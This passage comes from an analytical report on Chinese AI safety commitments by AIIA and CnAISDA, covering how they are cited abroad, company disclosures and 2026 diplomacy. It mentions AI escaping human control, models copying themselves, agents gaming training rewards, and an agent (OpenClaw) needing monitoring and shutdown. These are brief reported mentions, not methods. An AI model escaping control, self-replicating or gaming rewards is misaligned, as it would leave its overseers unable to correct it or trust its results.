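It is still tenable to make the weaker claim that China likes to have its own text beside the foreign one and sometimes publishes it first. AIIA's commitments fit this version of Singer's claim well, but they would also fit it if no diplomat had asked for them. CAICT's staff could have worked out for themselves that Huawei or China Mobile would sign a Chinese document more readily than a British one.

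## How the commitments have been used abroad and kept at home since 2025

The summaries of Chinese leaders' speeches in Davos and Paris do not mention AIIA's commitments. Five months after the Paris summit, CAICT presented a revised version at WAIC under the name of CnAISDA, the network China had launched in Paris. The audience included some of the world's best-known AI scientists. Foreign and Chinese reports now cite the commitments regularly, but there is still little evidence about whether companies keep them.

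### Why the government backs CnAISDA

The most detailed account of CnAISDA comes from Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and examined hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found few signs that the network, whose main job is to represent China abroad, was taking on domestic work. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do so separately. According to Elmgren and colleagues, it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese after WAIC in 2025.

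Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, rather than out of deep concern about AI safety. They had to infer this because officials had said little about the network in public. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's WAIC, describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement shows that the government backs CnAISDA but does not establish its motive.

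The finding applies to CnAISDA, not to AIIA, whose founders had industrial aims. It bears on the commitments only from July 2025, when CnAISDA put its name to them. Even then, CAICT had its own reasons for backing them. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to matter mainly because it gives its member institutions more influence. Launching a text in front of winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, would have raised CAICT's standing in Beijing whether or not it impressed any foreign government.

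### The July 2025 Framework

On 26 July 2025 CnAISDA hosted a WAIC plenary on AI development and safety, the conference's first main session to focus on safety. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio attended. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT and AIIA released the July 2025 Framework there with representatives of Tsinghua University and other member institutions. According to Concordia AI, the Framework kept the first five commitments unchanged, revised the sixth and added a seventh.

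In the revised sixth commitment, companies promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to prevent such abuse. The text doesn't define these scenarios. At the same session, Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so he probably had such cases in mind. The revision also drops the 2024 text's references to AI agents and robots, along with the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was that text's only allusion to loss of control.

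That omission is surprising because loss of control was a prominent subject in Shanghai that week. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April, warned at WAIC that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement with a similar warning. CAICT probably didn't revise the sixth commitment only to please foreign safety experts, since it cut the one phrase that touched on their greatest fear. It may have preferred promises that companies knew how to keep.

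The seventh commitment is closer to diplomacy. Companies promise to join global dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of managing risks. They also promise to educate the public and train people in AI skills, "with a focus on bridging the global intelligence divide". The Chinese version of CnAISDA's text has only 弥合智能鸿沟, "bridging the intelligence divide", without "global". A Chinese reader could take this to mean teaching people at home to use AI, whereas the English suggests helping poorer countries, which Chinese diplomats often talk about. The translator widened the meaning for foreign readers, much as in the preamble's sentence about trust.

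WAIC published a Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. Its 13 proposals include international exchanges of good practice on safety and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The exchanges resemble the seventh commitment, and companies that had signed a safety pledge would have something to contribute to them. However, the Framework doesn't mention the plan. Concordia AI points out that the plan came out in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and that nobody has publicly identified a government body to carry it out.

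CAICT announced afterwards that foreign participants had highly praised China's efforts to get leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments and act on them. The announcement doesn't name any of these participants, so it is poor evidence of what foreigners thought and better evidence of what CAICT wanted its Chinese readers to believe. Foreign approval is also useful to a state think tank at home.

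CAICT still did not treat the commitments as foreign policy, however. A report it published in January 2026 covers international cooperation, regulation and industry practice separately. It puts CnAISDA's activity at WAIC under international cooperation, but both versions of the commitments under industry practice.

### How others cite the commitments

The most prominent foreign citation is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chaired. More than 100 experts contributed, with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The report mentions the commitments in one sentence, directly before the Seoul Commitments, and describes both as voluntary transparency commitments, although only one of AIIA's original six is about transparency. It does not mention that the Seoul signatories promised to set risk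 thresholds and the Chinese signatories did not.

Chinese state media soon made use of this. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, covered a Washington seminar on the report for China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper. Xu wrote that TC260's framework "was highlighted", alongside the commitments that AIIA had coordinated among 17 Chinese companies. "Highlighted" overstates what was a single sentence. Xu also left out the report's warning that there is little evidence about how far companies meet their voluntary commitments. Still, the commitments appear only briefly near the end of a long article, so it did little to advertise them, if that was the aim.

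In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation that holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, cited the commitments in its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). According to the main text, leading developers have made shared promises about safety testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when to release a model and how to reduce risks. A footnote to this sentence lists the Seoul Commitments and then AIIA's, although AIIA's text covers neither thresholds nor release decisions. An academic at the University of Cambridge co-led the project, but the information about AIIA came from CAICT, the alliance's secretariat. The footnote cites CAICT's January report, and Wei Kai and several CAICT colleagues were among the contributors to the conference's report.

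Independent researchers have also made the commitments sound stronger than they are. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the signatories as promising continuous testing that includes "alignment checks", meaning tests of whether a model does what its developers intend. Neither the Chinese nor the English text of July 2025 contains such a promise, and Concordia AI found no change in the testing commitment since 2024. This is probably a mistake, since Zhang and colleagues have no obvious reason to flatter AIIA, but it shows that the commitments can gain a better reputation abroad without any effort by Chinese diplomats.

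### What the companies have disclosed

At WAIC in 2025, CAICT and AIIA launched a website where 18 companies described how they were carrying out the original six commitments. It lists 43 practices in areas such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic", with little detail on what each company does.

The website also named five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin. They brought the total to 22, which was still CAICT's count in January 2026. CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies that made disclosures. If all of them were signatories, four signatories had made none, and at least 13 of the original 17 had taken part. That would be a respectable response rate for a voluntary exercise, but a company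 could take part by describing its procedures in general terms.

Nobody appears to have checked these descriptions independently. CAICT promised testing and verification when it announced the Framework, but in January 2026 it was still proposing tests and work with third parties to make sure disclosures were true. Ten months later, the World Internet Conference listed verifying safety commitments among the tasks ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside checks on Western companies' safety frameworks as limited too.

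CAICT tests models itself, which gives some evidence beyond the companies' own accounts. Zhang and colleagues report that in November 2025 it published an evaluation of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. All three developers had signed the commitments. The ratings don't show that any developer broke the commitments, which are so loose that it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

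AIIA's AI Safety Benchmark has provided less information about severe risks than first seemed likely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the updates had narrowed. The first round in 2024 included questions about seeking power and harming humanity, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. CAICT has since described a second version of the benchmark with five areas, one of them frontier risks. Customers in finance or medicine care a great deal about hallucination, so the narrower updates suit a body that serves industry better than one trying to reassure foreign governments.

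AIIA also addressed users at home in its response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and MIIT warned about the agent's security through a vulnerability database it runs. AIIA then issued detailed practical guidance, telling organisations to monitor OpenClaw in real time and shut down abnormal behaviour at once.

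### DeepSeek and the second round

Elmgren and colleagues wrote after WAIC that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. The charge matters because they regard compliance as a key test of how serious China is about AI safety, and DeepSeek was then China's most famous AI developer.

The claim probably rests on a misunderstanding of the July 2025 Framework, which can also be read as a plan for further work that companies could not yet sign. The preamble supports this reading. It says that the members of CnAISDA launched the text, and those members are research institutions, not companies like DeepSeek. CAICT's announcement promised to put the Framework into practice with companies that had already signed. In January 2026 CAICT reported how many signatories the 2024 commitments had but gave no figure for the Framework.

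Zhang and colleagues, however, write that five new companies signed the updated version. These are presumably the five named on the website, which CAICT appears to count as signatories of the 2024 text. If so, no company had signed the Framework separately, and DeepSeek's absence means very little. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference still cited the 2024 commitments as the text companies had signed.

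It is fairer to criticize DeepSeek's own record. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the evaluations. By October 2026 a little more was known about its methods, and Concordia AI's newsletter covered how DeepSeek tries to stop AI agents from gaming the rewards used in training. None of this would violate the commitments, which require companies to publish research findings but not the results of particular safety tests.

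### The Chinese signatories of Seoul

The Seoul Commitments are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. Zhang and colleagues reported in November 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had done so. They repeated the finding in the version they presented at a conference in June 2026. Five of the other 17 signatories had also failed to publish one, for a total of eight out of 20.

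All three Chinese companies failed, compared with fewer than a third of the others, but three is too few to support a conclusion about Chinese companies in general. Foreign companies have also weakened their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate.

A lack of expertise in China cannot explain the failure either, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that Zhipu or MiniMax could have adapted. It sets early-warning "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Zhipu has taken some precautions without publishing a framework, and Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model in September 2026. A Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese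 developers had published results of risk evaluations.

This record weakens the idea that Beijing uses company pledges mainly to win trust abroad. Publishing three frameworks would have taken little effort, and foreign experts would have noticed. If officials wanted the companies to publish, they either didn't press them or failed to persuade them. AIIA's commitments don't require a published framework, so a company can keep the domestic pledge while breaking the international one.

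### AIIA and the diplomacy of 2026

China's AI diplomacy became much more ambitious in 2026, and heads of state and ministers conducted it. Xi opened WAIC on 17 July with a keynote address, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) notes that he had never attended in person before. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also attended, according to *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026).

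None of these accounts shows AIIA taking part in Xi's visit. Wei Kai, who works for both AIIA and CAICT, commented on the visit, but Fudan University (2026) identifies him only as the director of CAICT's AI institute. It reproduced his remarks alongside images from state television.

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body at WAIC a year earlier. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. It doesn't mention AIIA, as one would expect, since only governments could join. The other signatories included Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. A consultant quoted by Fortune (2026) saw the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. A safety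 pledge by Chinese companies is of little use in a contest over supply chains and alliances.

According to the World Internet Conference's summary, the conference's official statement addressed safety by calling for laws, technical monitoring, early risk warnings and emergency response, along with international mechanisms for managing crises. Xi had called for the same monitoring, warning and response systems at a Politburo meeting in April 2025. These are tasks for governments, and they draw more on China's system for handling disasters than on companies' commitments.

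It is unknown whether AIIA contributed to three other Chinese projects: MIIT's international plan on AI ethics, a state safety benchmark, and a pact on AI agents that CAICT led at Wuzhen in November 2026. AIIA is more likely to have contributed to the pact than to the other two, given its ties to CAICT and its earlier guidance on agents. But CAICT also acts without AIIA, so its leadership of the pact does not show that AIIA was involved.

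The new organisation could also affect CnAISDA, the commitments' main outlet abroad. Well before the signing, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That seems doubtful, because an organisation of 29 states cannot easily act as China's counterpart to the British or American institute. If it does replace CnAISDA, CAICT will need another way to present the commitments to foreigners, and an intergovernmental body has no obvious place for a pledge by companies.
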